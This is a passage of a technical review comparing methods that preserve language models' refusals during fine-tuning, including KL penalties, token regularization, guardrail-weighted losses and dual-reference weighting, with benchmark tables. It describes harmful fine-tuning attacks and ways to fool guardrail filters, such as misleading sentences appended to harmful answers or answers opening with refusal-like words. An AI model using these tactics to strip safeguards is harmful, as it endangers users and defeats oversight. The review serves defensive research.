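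Restricting the KL to safety tokens lowered the ASR on all three benchmarks, but by only 4 points on HarmBench. The second reference lowered it by 41 points on HarmBench and also produced the largest improvement on the other two. Nobody has combined that reference with a full-vocabulary KL, so that combination might do nearly as well as the restricted version.

The position decay looks like a poor trade. It raised the ASR by 3.5 points on JailbreakBench and 3 on HarmBench, but lowered it by 1 point on StrongREJECT. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance in a single run. A provider mainly concerned with safety would do better to leave it out.

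The full-vocabulary result is also surprisingly weak. Under the balance formula for a true KL penalty, a λ of 3 would let the probability of "Sure" rise from 0.1% to only about 25%, so most harmful requests should still get a refusal. The measured ASR of 73% on HarmBench suggests that the full KL penalty was weaker than this, or that the formula is a poor guide when all positions share the same weights. The researchers don't give a separate λ for this result or show that they tuned it. They report that too strong a full KL penalty blocks the task, but they don't plot safety against accuracy for each version, so the comparison may favour the selective one.

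A full KL can work well when it applies to the right prompts. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view from PACT, arguing that training on refusal tokens alone ignores safety information in the rest of the distribution. Its method, SafeGrad, computes a full-vocabulary KL on separate safety examples and adjusts the task's gradient when the two conflict. On Llama-3.1-8B with the news data, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports these results for the two methods:

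| Method | Accuracy | StrongREJECT ASR | JailbreakBench ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | 87.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| PACT | 87.8% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

PACT did clearly better than SafeGrad on HarmBench, but the two otherwise performed similarly. Choosing prompts that call for a refusal may therefore be an alternative to choosing refusal words. SafeGrad needs a supply of safety examples, whereas PACT needs harmful questions only to build its token list.

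### A penalty on one or two words

Safety token regularization, the second method, is much simpler. Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, choose "I", "cannot" and "can't" by hand from common refusals and penalise changes in their logits at every position:

L = cross-entropy + λ · (1/T) · Σ_t Σ_k (ℓ_t,k − ℓ⁰_t,k)².

Here T is the number of positions, ℓ_t,k is the fine-tuned model's logit for safety token k at position t, and ℓ⁰_t,k is the same logit in the frozen aligned model. A logit that moves by 2 in either direction adds 4 to the sum.

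This penalty doesn't directly protect a word's probability either. Suppose the logit of "I" is 10, the logit of "Sure" is 3, and all other tokens have negligible probability. "I" then has a probability of 99.9%. If the logit of "Sure" rises to 17, the probability of "I" falls to 0.09%, but the penalty remains zero because the logit of "I" hasn't changed. As with PACT, the only possible protection against this is that all the logits depend on the same internal vector.

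Bach and Tran tested the penalty with LoRA. The table shows the percentage of responses that a safety classifier flagged as harmful. Alpaca is harmless instruction data. The rank determines how many weights LoRA adds.

| Model and training data | Original | LoRA | "I" | "cannot" | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca, rank 16 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 2.9 | 3.4 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca, rank 32 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – |
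| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca, rank 16 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 3.1 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca, rank 32 | 1.4 | 14.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 0.0 | 62.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 12.7 | 47.3 | 13.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |

Constraining a single word was enough to prevent almost all the damage in these runs, although the runs made 5 passes over the harmful examples on Llama-2 and 30 on Llama 3. Bach and Tran report no results for "can't". On Alpaca, the penalty with λ at 1 raised the loss on held-out examples only from 0.79 to 0.80.

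λ was chosen separately for each setting, and was generally larger for high-risk data and smaller for harmless data. A provider can't tune λ to files it hasn't seen, so the results would be more convincing if a single value had both protected the model on harmful data and preserved performance on ordinary tasks.

The commonsense experiments used a small λ of 0.1. With the penalty, average accuracy was 67.8% at LoRA rank 16 and 70.8% at rank 64, compared with 66.8% and 54.8% for ordinary LoRA. Ordinary LoRA got worse as the rank increased, which suggests that those runs were unstable and the penalty steadied them. A lower learning rate might have done the same. The ASR was at most 0.19% for every method on these tasks, so the results don't show how well such a small λ protects refusals.

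As a control, Bach and Tran repeated the Alpaca test with randomly chosen tokens and found that constraining these also made the model safer. The method may therefore work partly because holding almost any logits steady limits how far the model drifts, as a low learning rate does, and not only because it constrains refusal words such as "I" and "cannot".

### Does position or vocabulary matter more?

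Neither study settles whether constraining only refusal words is enough, because those words mostly occur at the start of a response. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* notes that refusal phrases usually appear within the first 5 to 10 tokens. A penalty on "I" and "cannot" throughout a response may therefore help mainly at the same few positions that the constrained loss targets.

The results show that a method can protect refusals without constraining every opening token, but they provide little evidence that the exact list matters. PACT remained fairly stable when the researchers increased the list from 50 to 1,600 tokens. They used random tokens only in the test on the base model, whereas Bach and Tran used random tokens in training and found that they helped.

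Safety training also changes much more than refusal words. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens the base model favours more than the aligned model does are mostly punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. When Llama-3.1-8B was forced to begin its response with four harmful tokens, making these formatting tokens less likely throughout generation cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most ability tests. Preserving the effects of safety training may therefore require constraining tokens that have no obvious connection to refusing.

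A direct test would compare four versions of the same KL penalty, applied either to the safety tokens or to the whole vocabulary, and either at the first five positions or at all of them. λ would need to be tuned separately for each version, and the versions compared at the same task accuracy. Applying the penalty to random words that are as common as the safety tokens would show whether the choice of words matters.

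### Refusals in other words and languages

A short word list fits Llama-2 well because its refusals are so uniform, but other refusals may contain none of the three words Bach and Tran chose. The annotation instructions in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cover explicit refusals such as "is not something I can assist with", as well as responses that lecture the user or offer a safer alternative without ever declining. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that refusals by 16 recent models were mostly explicit, but the paper's categories also include implicit refusals and explanations that delay the first refusal phrase.

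Models can also learn to be safe without stock refusal phrases. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models whose safety training contained only explanations, with no statement of refusal, still rarely complied with harmful requests. They also answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful. Unlike a fixed list of "I", "cannot" and "can't", PACT could partly adapt to such a model because it builds its list from the model's own responses.

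An attacker can exploit the ambiguity of these words too. Hu and colleagues changed every harmful training answer to begin "I can help with this", and standard fine-tuning still raised the ASR from 4% to 100%. "I" and "can" are both on PACT's list for Qwen, so the first two words of these answers look like the start of a refusal. The penalty could still make the rest of the answer harder to learn, but neither study tests this attack against it.

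The difference between constraining words and constraining positions is clearer in reasoning models because, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out, their first tokens aren't the refusal. A word-based penalty would still apply to a later refusal, but also to every "I" and "can" in the reasoning.

The English list doesn't cover the words used in refusals in other languages. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), which uses its own English list to adjust responses during generation, suggests collecting refusals from each model and language and extracting their most frequent openings. PACT's scoring could do something similar, given harmful questions in each language and a model that already refuses them reliably.

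That second condition often fails. *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) measured how often Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, refused the same harmful prompts in four languages. The refusal rate was 71.1% in English, 66.3% in Chinese, 59.8% in Korean and 50.9% in Swahili. A token list for the languages with lower rates would be drawn partly from responses that weren't refusals.

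Their study also shows why testing only in English isn't enough. After fine-tuning on harmless data in English, Korean and Chinese, the share of Korean answers that a guardrail model flagged as harmful rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. The rise was about as large when the training data contained no Korean. Three native speakers from outside the team also found a rise, but only about 40 to 75% as large as the one the guardrail model measured. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning in other languages usually shifts safety more than fine-tuning in English, sometimes towards more refusals.

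A full-vocabulary KL may help here. When Nikkumbh and colleagues ran SafeGrad, which uses one, with 47 of the model's own refusals in English, Korean and Chinese, the Korean rise shrank from 12.7 points to 4.4. Adding five copies of the same refusals to the ordinary training data reduced it further, but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Both approaches need examples of refusals in users' languages, but not a list of refusal words. There are no published results outside English for PACT or safety token regularization.

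## Can the constraint follow the content of a response instead of its position?

The constrained loss slows learning on the first five tokens of every response, whether the response is a database query or a guide to writing malware. Several newer methods instead weight each token by its content, using another model to estimate which parts of the training data are harmful. In the papers that introduced them, these methods usually preserved refusals better than the fixed position weights did, even when the harmful text started late in the response. But the provider has to rely on a guardrail model, a deliberately unsafe reference model or a set of safety prompts.

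### Deleting whole examples

The simplest way to use content is to filter the training data and leave the loss unchanged. A guardrail model classifies each training example, and the provider deletes the ones it labels unsafe. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the 100 harmful examples. The last two columns give the share of responses that GPT-4o judged safe.

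| Training | Harmful examples missed | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| No filter | – | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Filter with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 56.4% | 79.2% |
| Filter with Llama-Guard-3-8B | 18% | 40.6% | 56.4% |
| Granite filter, misleading sentence after each harmful answer | 34% | 3.6% | 14.8% |

Filtering did better than the constrained loss on this model, but it needs a very accurate guardrail. Missing three examples out of a hundred lowered the HEx-PHI score by 19 points, and the last row shows that a customer can easily raise the number of misses. The model learns all of any example that passes the filter at full strength, including any harmful part.

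### Scoring a response as it unfolds

STAR-DSS, the method that *Shape it Up!* proposes, uses the same guardrail but applies it to unfinished responses. The guardrail receives the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, then the prompt and a few more, and so on. Each time, the software takes the guardrail's logits for the words "safe" and "unsafe" and converts them into a score:

s = σ(logit of "safe" − logit of "unsafe").

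The score is near 1 when the text so far looks safe and near 0 when it looks harmful. The average score stayed near 0 throughout the answer on the 100 harmful examples and near 1 on school mathematics. When a harmless-sounding sentence preceded each harmful answer, the score started high and dropped as the answer turned harmful.

The researchers divide each response into chunks of five tokens and give every token in chunk k the score s_k, computed at the end of that chunk. The loss is

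L = Σ_k Σ_(t in chunk k) [ s_k · (−log p_t) + (1 − s_k) · λ · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_aligned) ],

where p_t is the current probability of the training token, π_θ and π_aligned are the two models' next-token distributions at position t, and λ is 0.5. Safe chunks therefore get ordinary cross-entropy, while unsafe chunks get a pull towards the aligned model.

Suppose an answer starts with some harmless history, which scores 0.95, and then gives dangerous instructions, which score 0.05. The loss for each token of the history is 0.95 times the cross-entropy plus 0.025 times the KL divergence. For each token of the instructions, it is 0.05 times the cross-entropy plus 0.475 times the KL divergence. The harmful text still has a small influence because the score never reaches zero.

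How far can that influence go? For a training token with aligned probability a, considered in isolation, the two terms balance at the probability p that satisfies

s/p = (1 − s) · λ · log[ p(1 − a) / (a(1 − p)) ].

The table gives the solution for a token that starts at 0.001.

| Guardrail score | Probability at which learning stops |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.95 | nearly 100% |

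The constrained loss has no such stopping point, so the two methods differ in more than where they apply. With a score of 0.05, longer training alone won't make the harmful token likely. But an uncertain guardrail score lets the token's probability reach about a third, and the limit disappears if the guardrail confidently scores harmful content as safe.

Scoring happens before training. With Granite Guardian-3.1-2B on eight A40 graphics processors, scoring 100 mathematics solutions took 15 seconds and scoring 100 harmful answers took 26. At that rate, 10,000 mathematics solutions would take 25 minutes, or two hours with a score for every token. Smaller chunks led to somewhat safer responses. In a test with the misleading final sentence, 73.6% of HEx-PHI responses were safe with one-token chunks, 70.6% with five-token chunks and 65.2% with fifteen-token chunks. Training also needs the aligned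 model's full next-token distribution for the KL term.

### Results on harmful and mixed data

These results are for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with Granite Guardian-3.1-2B as the guardrail for both filtering and STAR-DSS. The mixed dataset is school mathematics with 5% harmful examples.

| Training data and measure | Standard | Filtering | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only: safe on HEx-PHI | 4.9% | 56.4% | 72.1% |
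| Harmful only: safe on AdvBench | 3.3% | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| Mixed: safe on HEx-PHI | 5.2% | 41.8% | 85.5% |
| Mixed: safe on AdvBench | 4.2% | 55.2% | 95.0% |
| Mixed: mathematics accuracy | 33.0% | 34.7% | 36.4% |

On purely harmful data, STAR-DSS almost restored the original model's safety. The paper's headline 20.41% improvement over filtering is the average of two relative gains. The absolute gains are 15.8 percentage points on HEx-PHI and 10.2 on AdvBench.

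STAR-DSS's lead over filtering is much larger on the mixed data, probably because it uses the harmful examples in training. Filtering leaves only the mathematics, which contains no refusals to practise. STAR-DSS uses the customer's harmful examples as prompts on which the model must keep behaving like the original aligned model, so they take the place of a safety dataset. This doesn't explain why the mixed run ended up 10 points safer on HEx-PHI than the original model, since training a model to stay close to the original shouldn't make it safer than the original.

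The method also works where the constrained loss failed most clearly. When each harmful answer in the training data followed a refusal sentence, 78.2% of HEx-PHI responses and 91.9% of AdvBench responses were still safe. The refusal sentence gets a high score and the model learns it, but the score falls once the harmful answer begins. Across five other models trained on the harmful examples, safety stayed close to the original level or rose above it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe HEx-PHI responses rose from 61.8% before fine-tuning to 80.0% after.

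Two other groups have since used STAR-DSS as a baseline. They confirmed that it reduces harm, but found losses in accuracy that the original paper did not. Liu and colleagues trained all the weights. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA in *SLDR*, a paper about repairing models after fine-tuning. Both groups trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell gives the result of standard fine-tuning, then of STAR-DSS.

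| Study, model and task | Harmful responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 27.6% → 16.8% | 64.7% → 57.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, film reviews | 34.2% → 18.9% | 94.5% → 95.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, news topics | 31.0% → 16.9% | 90.3% → 89.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 12.3% → 1.7% | 72.1% → 73.7% |
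| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 11.4% → 1.2% | 92.4% → 85.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, news topics | 14.3% → 1.6% | 83.0% → 72.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Mistral-7B, film reviews | 49.4% → 7.4% | 95.2% → 60.8% |

The two studies' results conflict on which tasks lose accuracy. Their results without any harmful examples are even harder to explain. In those runs, nearly every score should be close to 1, which makes the loss almost identical to cross-entropy. Yet accuracy fell from 67.2% to 59.8% on mathematics in the first study, and from 92.4% to 84.8% on film reviews in the second. Either the guardrail gave much of this harmless text a low score, or the re-runs differed from the published method. Neither study reports the scores, which would show which explanation is correct.

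### How much depends on the guardrail?

*Shape it Up!* repeated the run on purely harmful data with four guardrails. The miss rates come from classifying complete examples.

| Guardrail | Harmful examples missed | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 72.1% | 89.4% |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 15% | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 18% | 75.5% | 90.2% |

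The paper states that safety falls as the guardrail's miss rate rises, but the guardrail with the most misses produced the safest model. The paper also states that STAR-DSS loses only 3.84 points with a weaker guardrail, compared with 22.88 for filtering. However, the 3.84 points are the difference between the two Granite models, which miss the same share of examples. STAR-DSS does even better when both methods are compared on the same pair of guardrails. Switching from Granite 2B to Llama Guard 8B lowered filtering's safety score on AdvBench by 22.9 points and raised that of STAR-DSS by 0.8.

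This tolerance makes sense because a filter turns a score of 0.6 into full acceptance, whereas STAR-DSS still gives part of the weight to the KL term. Even if 18 of 100 harmful examples get through, the other 82 still pull the model towards refusing. An ending that misleads the guardrail is also less useful to an attacker, because the guardrail scores the earlier chunks before the ending appears. With the misleading final sentence that made filtering fail, 70.9% of STAR-DSS responses on HEx-PHI and 84.6% on AdvBench were safe.

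All four guardrails still caught more than 80% of the harmful examples, so the test doesn't show what happens when a guardrail misses most of them.

### The bound on harmfulness

STAR-DSS comes with a theorem that limits how harmful the fine-tuned model can become:

Harm(fine-tuned) ≤ Harm(aligned) + √(2ε) + δ.

Harm is the probability that a model's response is harmful, averaged over a set of prompts. ε is the average KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the aligned one, summed over all tokens in a response. δ is the highest probability that the guardrail accepts a harmful chunk.

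The proof divides the fine-tuned model's harmful responses into those in which the guardrail would flag at least one chunk and those in which it would flag none. The first two terms limit the harm from the first group. A response in the second group contains a harmful chunk that the guardrail missed, which happens with probability at most δ. A less accurate guardrail therefore gives a weaker guarantee.

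The first two terms are enough by themselves. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. It implies that harm can rise by at most √(ε/2), regardless of which responses the guardrail flags. The paper proves a version of this as a step towards its theorem. The guardrail's misses still matter in practice because the model learns the missed harmful text through cross-entropy, which raises ε.

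The theorem gives only a weak guarantee, and the experiments are much better evidence for the method. Even with the sharper bound of √(ε/2), limiting the rise in harm to 10 percentage points requires ε to be at most 0.02 for an entire response, or 0.0001 per token for a 200-token response. When ε is above 2, the bound exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. The paper reports no measured values of ε, and its argument that training keeps ε small treats divergence on the customer's texts as divergence on the model's own responses. The guardrail's scores involve no randomness, so it either accepts a given chunk or doesn't, and a single harmful chunk that it accepts makes the worst-case δ equal to 1.

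### Comparing two reference models

A provider can also locate harmful tokens without a guardrail by training a second reference model to be unsafe. If the unsafe model assigns a token a much higher probability than a safe model does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) filter individual tokens in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*. They train one model on harmful examples and another on good task examples, then score each token in the customer's data by its log-probability under the first model minus its log-probability under the second. They exclude the 10% of tokens with the highest scores from the loss, but the model still receives those tokens as context for later ones.

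The fine-tuning data combined 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared each resulting model's responses with those of a model given standard fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it rated the token-filtered model's responses better on 87.5% of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI and 68.4% of ordinary requests. For SEAL, which removes whole examples, the figures were 68.8% and 57.4%. These percentages don't measure how often any of the models gave harmful responses.

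The study also tests an extreme version of the position-based approach, which excludes the first five tokens of every response from the loss. This made the model safer than standard fine-tuning did, but worse at ordinary tasks. Some later tokens, such as the seventh, had also shifted clearly towards the unsafe model, so a fixed cut-off leaves some of the harmful signal in place.

An and colleagues weight tokens instead of removing them. Their method, Dual-Reference SFT, was designed for harmful content hidden inside otherwise harmless examples. The positive reference is the aligned model. The negative reference is a copy of it after one pass over 2,500 unsafe examples from a separate dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. Let a_t and u_t be the probabilities that the aligned and unsafe references give to the training token. The method first computes

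η_t = 1 − 4 · min( a_t/(a_t + u_t), ½ ),

which is −1 when the aligned model finds the token at least as likely as the unsafe one does, and approaches 1 when it finds the token far less likely. The loss has the same form as the constrained loss, but subtracts a second log-ratio:

L = −Σ_t (1/β) · log σ( β · [log(p_t/a_t) − η_t · log(p_t/u_t)] ).

Differentiating this multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by (1 − η_t) times a sigmoid factor. Because β is only 0.001, the sigmoid stays close to one half throughout training, and the weight is approximately

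w_t ≈ min( 1, 2a_t/(a_t + u_t) ).

For example, if "Sure" has a probability of 0.001 under the aligned model and 0.5 under the unsafe one, its weight is about 0.004. If the two models agree on the next word of a mathematics solution, its weight is 1. Although An and colleagues derive the loss from DPO, in practice it is ordinary cross-entropy with a fixed weight for each token, and it doesn't pull the model back towards the aligned one. Harmful tokens have a low weight from the first step, whereas the constrained loss starts by training at full strength. This explains why warm-up made no difference. On Llama-2, the ASR after training on the 100 harmful examples was 2.1% with and without it.

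An and colleagues plotted η by position and found that the suppression in harmful answers was concentrated on the early tokens. Their method has no built-in preference for early tokens, so this result independently supports the idea behind the constrained loss.

The second reference takes little compute. On Qwen2.5-7B with four H200 graphics processors, training it took 62 seconds, and computing the references' probabilities for about 8,000 mathematics examples took 52 seconds. Cutting the number of unsafe examples from 2,500 to 500 raised the ASR after training on BeaverTails only from 14.3% to 15.1%, but with 250 examples the ASR was 19.8%.

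The results depend strongly on how the harmful content appears in the data. Each cell gives the ASR after standard fine-tuning, then with two references.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 87.8% → 2.1% | 95.1% → 1.8% | 91.5% → 3.9% |
| Unsafe BeaverTails examples | 62.5% → 14.3% | 63.6% → 17.0% | 64.5% → 8.8% |
| Harmful content inside mathematics examples | 42.2% → 1.3% | 81.2% → 33.3% | 91.5% → 42.0% |
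| Harmful content inside summary examples | 77.2% → 48.7% | 83.3% → 40.9% | 90.0% → 75.4% |
| Harmless summaries | 22.1% → 2.1% | 20.5% → 14.2% | 24.8% → 13.6% |

The method works very well on openly harmful data. On the hidden content it was designed for, it beat the constrained loss in every case, but only one of the six results is low enough to be reassuring. The aligned model may become more likely to continue a harmful answer after a long stretch of helpful text, which would bring a_t closer to u_t and raise the weight. The paper doesn't report the weights for these examples. Task scores fell by at most about 4 points.

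The unsafe reference must also have learned about the kind of harm in the customer's file. If it has learned nothing relevant, the two references assign the same token probabilities and every token gets a weight of about 1. An and colleagues say that their method then reduces to the constrained loss. With their β, however, that loss would have a strength of 0.002 at every position, which is practically standard fine-tuning. They trained the reference on 19 categories of harm that overlap heavily with those in the attack data and didn't test a category it hadn't been trained on.

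### Limiting damage on safety prompts

Another approach, from *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026), lets the model learn the task as well as it can while limiting how many answers in a separate safety dataset become less likely. The paper calls this limit a chance constraint. The method doesn't try to find harmful tokens.

For each safety prompt, the method computes how far the log-probability of a stored safe answer has fallen below its value in the reference model. At most 5% of these log-probabilities may fall by more than 0.1, a drop that means the answer has lost about a tenth of its probability. Limiting the number of failures keeps a few severe ones from being hidden in an average over many prompts where nothing has changed.

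Counting failures gives no usable gradient, so the method replaces each count with max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0), where Δ is the fall in log-probability. This is 0 when nothing has changed, 1 at the threshold and larger beyond it, so keeping its average below 0.05 also keeps the share of failures below 5%. At each step, if the task update would push this average up too quickly, the method adds the smallest correction that prevents this. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged.

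A limit on measured harm differs from a limit on distribution drift, which also restricts harmless changes. A KL penalty, for example, penalizes a new house style for refusals as well as compliance with harmful requests. A limit on measured harm would allow the new style if the responses stayed safe. The chance constraint is narrower than a limit on drift because it applies only to safety prompts and only when the stored answer becomes less likely. But it still measures likelihood instead of harm, so a model that refuses in new words could violate it. Satisfying the constraint also doesn't determine what else the model might write, because any one long answer has a tiny probability. Entesari and Fazlyab leave for future work a constraint based on scores for the model's own responses.

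They tested the method with LoRA on data in which half the examples were harmful. "Reference" is the model after extra safety training but before fine-tuning on the task.

| Model and task | Harmful: reference | Harmful: standard | Harmful: constrained | Accuracy: standard → constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B, film reviews | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% → 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, mathematics | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% → 26.7% |
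| Qwen-3.5-9B, mathematics | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% → 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% → 26.8% |

The method kept harm at the reference level, even with this much harmful data, but it prevented most of the smaller Qwen model's improvement in mathematics. Because its limit is relative to the reference, it also preserves the reference's faults. The Llama reference gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the test prompts after extra safety training, which had raised the rate from 55.3%.

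The 5% limit also seems to have less effect than its definition suggests. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied it from 1% to 20% on the film reviews, harmful responses stayed between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend. One reason may be that they check the constraint on ten safety examples at a time, so a single failure puts the average at 0.1 or more, above the 5% limit. The extra gradient roughly doubles the time per step.

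### Is filtering enough?

Each of these methods still has settings that the provider must choose by hand: λ and the chunk size for STAR-DSS, the share of tokens to discard for token filtering, and two thresholds and a slope for the chance constraint. But the provider can choose them without guessing where in a response the harm will appear. Content-based weights can also allow justified changes in what the model refuses. For example, STAR-DSS lets the model learn a hospital's answers about overdoses if the guardrail scores them as safe, but resists them, as the constrained loss does, if the guardrail wrongly flags them.

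For a provider that has its own safe examples, the simple filter is a serious competitor. *Shape it Up!* also tested both methods with a set of harmful requests paired with safe answers added to the training data:

| Customer's data | Measure | Filtering | STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | Safe on HEx-PHI | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Harmful only | Safe on AdvBench | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Mathematics with harmful examples | Safe on HEx-PHI | 83.3% | 86.1% |
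| Mathematics with harmful examples | Safe on AdvBench | 94.2% | 97.5% |
| Mathematics with harmful examples | Mathematics accuracy | 35.6% | 35.1% |

The safe examples give the filtered model refusals to train on, which it otherwise lacks, and STAR-DSS's advantage shrinks to between 0.4 and 3.3 points. Filtering also needs only one guardrail score per example and doesn't require a second model during training or a change to the loss.

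Token-level methods are worth their extra complexity mainly when a filter is likely to miss harmful content. An and colleagues found that two guardrails, Granite Guardian-3.0-8B and ShieldGemma-9B, blocked far fewer harmful examples when the harmful content was embedded in harmless examples. STAR-DSS might handle such data better than a filter because it scores each stretch of a response separately, but nobody has published a test of this.

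When the customer's data is entirely harmless, a guardrail adds almost no protection. A filter deletes no examples, and STAR-DSS becomes standard fine-tuning, so any damage from the new openings remains. Weights from two references reduced that damage on summaries, though the ASR on Qwen and Gemma was still about 14%. The chance constraint doesn't depend on finding harm in the customer's file, so it could also apply here, but Entesari and Fazlyab report no run with fewer than 5% harmful examples.

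## Who can enforce the loss, and where does its protection stop?

Only the party that runs the training can enforce the constrained loss. The loss affects how updates are calculated during fine-tuning, but it doesn't make the aligned model more resistant to fine-tuning with a different loss. It therefore suits a fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the data and the provider trains the model. It gives no protection once the weights are public, because whoever fine-tunes them chooses the loss.

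*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well models keep their safeguards when someone modifies them, makes the same distinction for defences in general. A defence that acts during fine-tuning, or repairs the model afterwards, needs a provider who controls the process. For open-weight models, only changes made before release can have an effect.

Someone who downloads an aligned model can avoid the constrained loss by training with cross-entropy, the usual choice for supervised fine-tuning. So can a customer who downloads a model that a provider has fine-tuned with the constrained loss. A company that trains an open model itself can still choose to use the constrained loss, but this only guards against accidents.

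If a provider lets customers set the learning rate or the number of passes over the data, they can weaken the protection without changing β_t. If it lets them supply their own loss function, it can no longer rely on the constrained loss, though it can still inspect the data and test the fine-tuned model.

### What providers disclose

OpenAI and Microsoft both describe safeguards for fine-tuning, but neither company's documentation names a loss that protects refusals. After training, OpenAI tests the model in its 13 safety categories and tells the customer which ones the model failed. Its guide doesn't mention changing the training loss for safety.

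Microsoft describes checks at more stages. According to a March 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft stopped a training job if the data contained harmful content above a set severity. After training, Microsoft evaluates the model for harmful responses and logs only whether the customer may deploy it. Once the model is in use, filters check prompts and responses in real time.

Either company could use a protective loss without saying so, and these documents don't show what Google, Amazon or other providers do. Currently, a customer whose harmless data weakens the model's refusals may end up with a blocked model and have to train again. If a protective loss preserved the refusals, the first model might pass the test after training. The loss could also reduce behaviour that appears only with a secret trigger, which that test can miss. But it wouldn't replace the filters, which can catch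 harmful text regardless of why the model wrote it.

### Harm after the opening tokens

The loss strongly constrains only the first five tokens of a response, so its protection depends on those tokens determining what follows. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* found that the loss did not stop a model from learning harmful material that came later in a response.

Applying the strong constraint to the whole response is impractical because a uniform β of 2 ruined mathematics accuracy. Content-based methods can address harm at later positions, but they depend on other models or safety data. A provider that keeps the fixed schedule should assume that malicious customers know it, because the values are public.

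### Reinforcement learning without example answers

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a way to grade answers, and the model writes the answers. Training then makes better-graded answers more likely. The provider can't use the constrained loss unchanged, because that loss requires a fixed example response whose token probabilities can be computed in advance.

Providers have sold this kind of training. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists it for reasoning models only, with o4-mini as the one supported model. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Microsoft (2026) expanded its own service in April, making o4-mini training available from more than 13 regions and adding three models that customers can use as graders.

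A provider could try multiplying the reinforcement learning gradient by the same weight w_t, but this could erode the model's refusals faster. Supervised fine-tuning always pushes the training token's probability up, while reinforcement learning also pushes down the probability of tokens in poorly graded answers. Suppose the grader penalises refusals, and the first word of a refusal has already fallen to a tenth of its original probability. At β = 2, its weight is 1.98, so the formula would nearly double the gradient that is making the refusal less likely.

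A KL penalty avoids this problem because it pulls probabilities back in both directions. Common reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO already include one, and a provider could make it stronger for the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues derived their loss from a reinforcement learning problem, but their experiments all used example responses, as did those in *Shape it Up!*, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* and the work of An and colleagues. None of them tested a stronger KL penalty on the opening tokens during reinforcement learning.

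There is some evidence that defences against harmful supervised training don't transfer well to reinforcement learning. *TOKEN BUNCHER* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of harmful training at equal computing budgets. Reinforcement learning weakened refusals more and did less damage to general abilities. Two defences designed for supervised training, RepNoise and CTRAP, reduced the harmfulness score after reinforcement learning by only 2.7% and 10.1%. The paper's own method reduced it by 52.4%. RepNoise and CTRAP change the model before release, so these figures don't measure the constrained loss, but they are a reason not to assume that it would work against reinforcement learning.

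Feng and colleagues' method makes a model's answers to harmful requests less varied. Reinforcement learning needs variation because the model learns from differences in grades. GRPO, for example, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's grade with the group's average. If every answer is a refusal with the same grade, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

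This suggests that protecting the opening tokens could help here too. If the model complies with a request once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers has a 0.8% chance of containing at least one compliant answer. If it complies 5% of the time, the chance is 34%. A penalty that keeps openings close to the aligned model's would therefore keep informative comparisons rare, at least for models that refuse firmly.

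### Long and repeated fine-tuning

The constrained loss only slows learning, so its protection should weaken as training continues, but the published results don't isolate the effect of training length.

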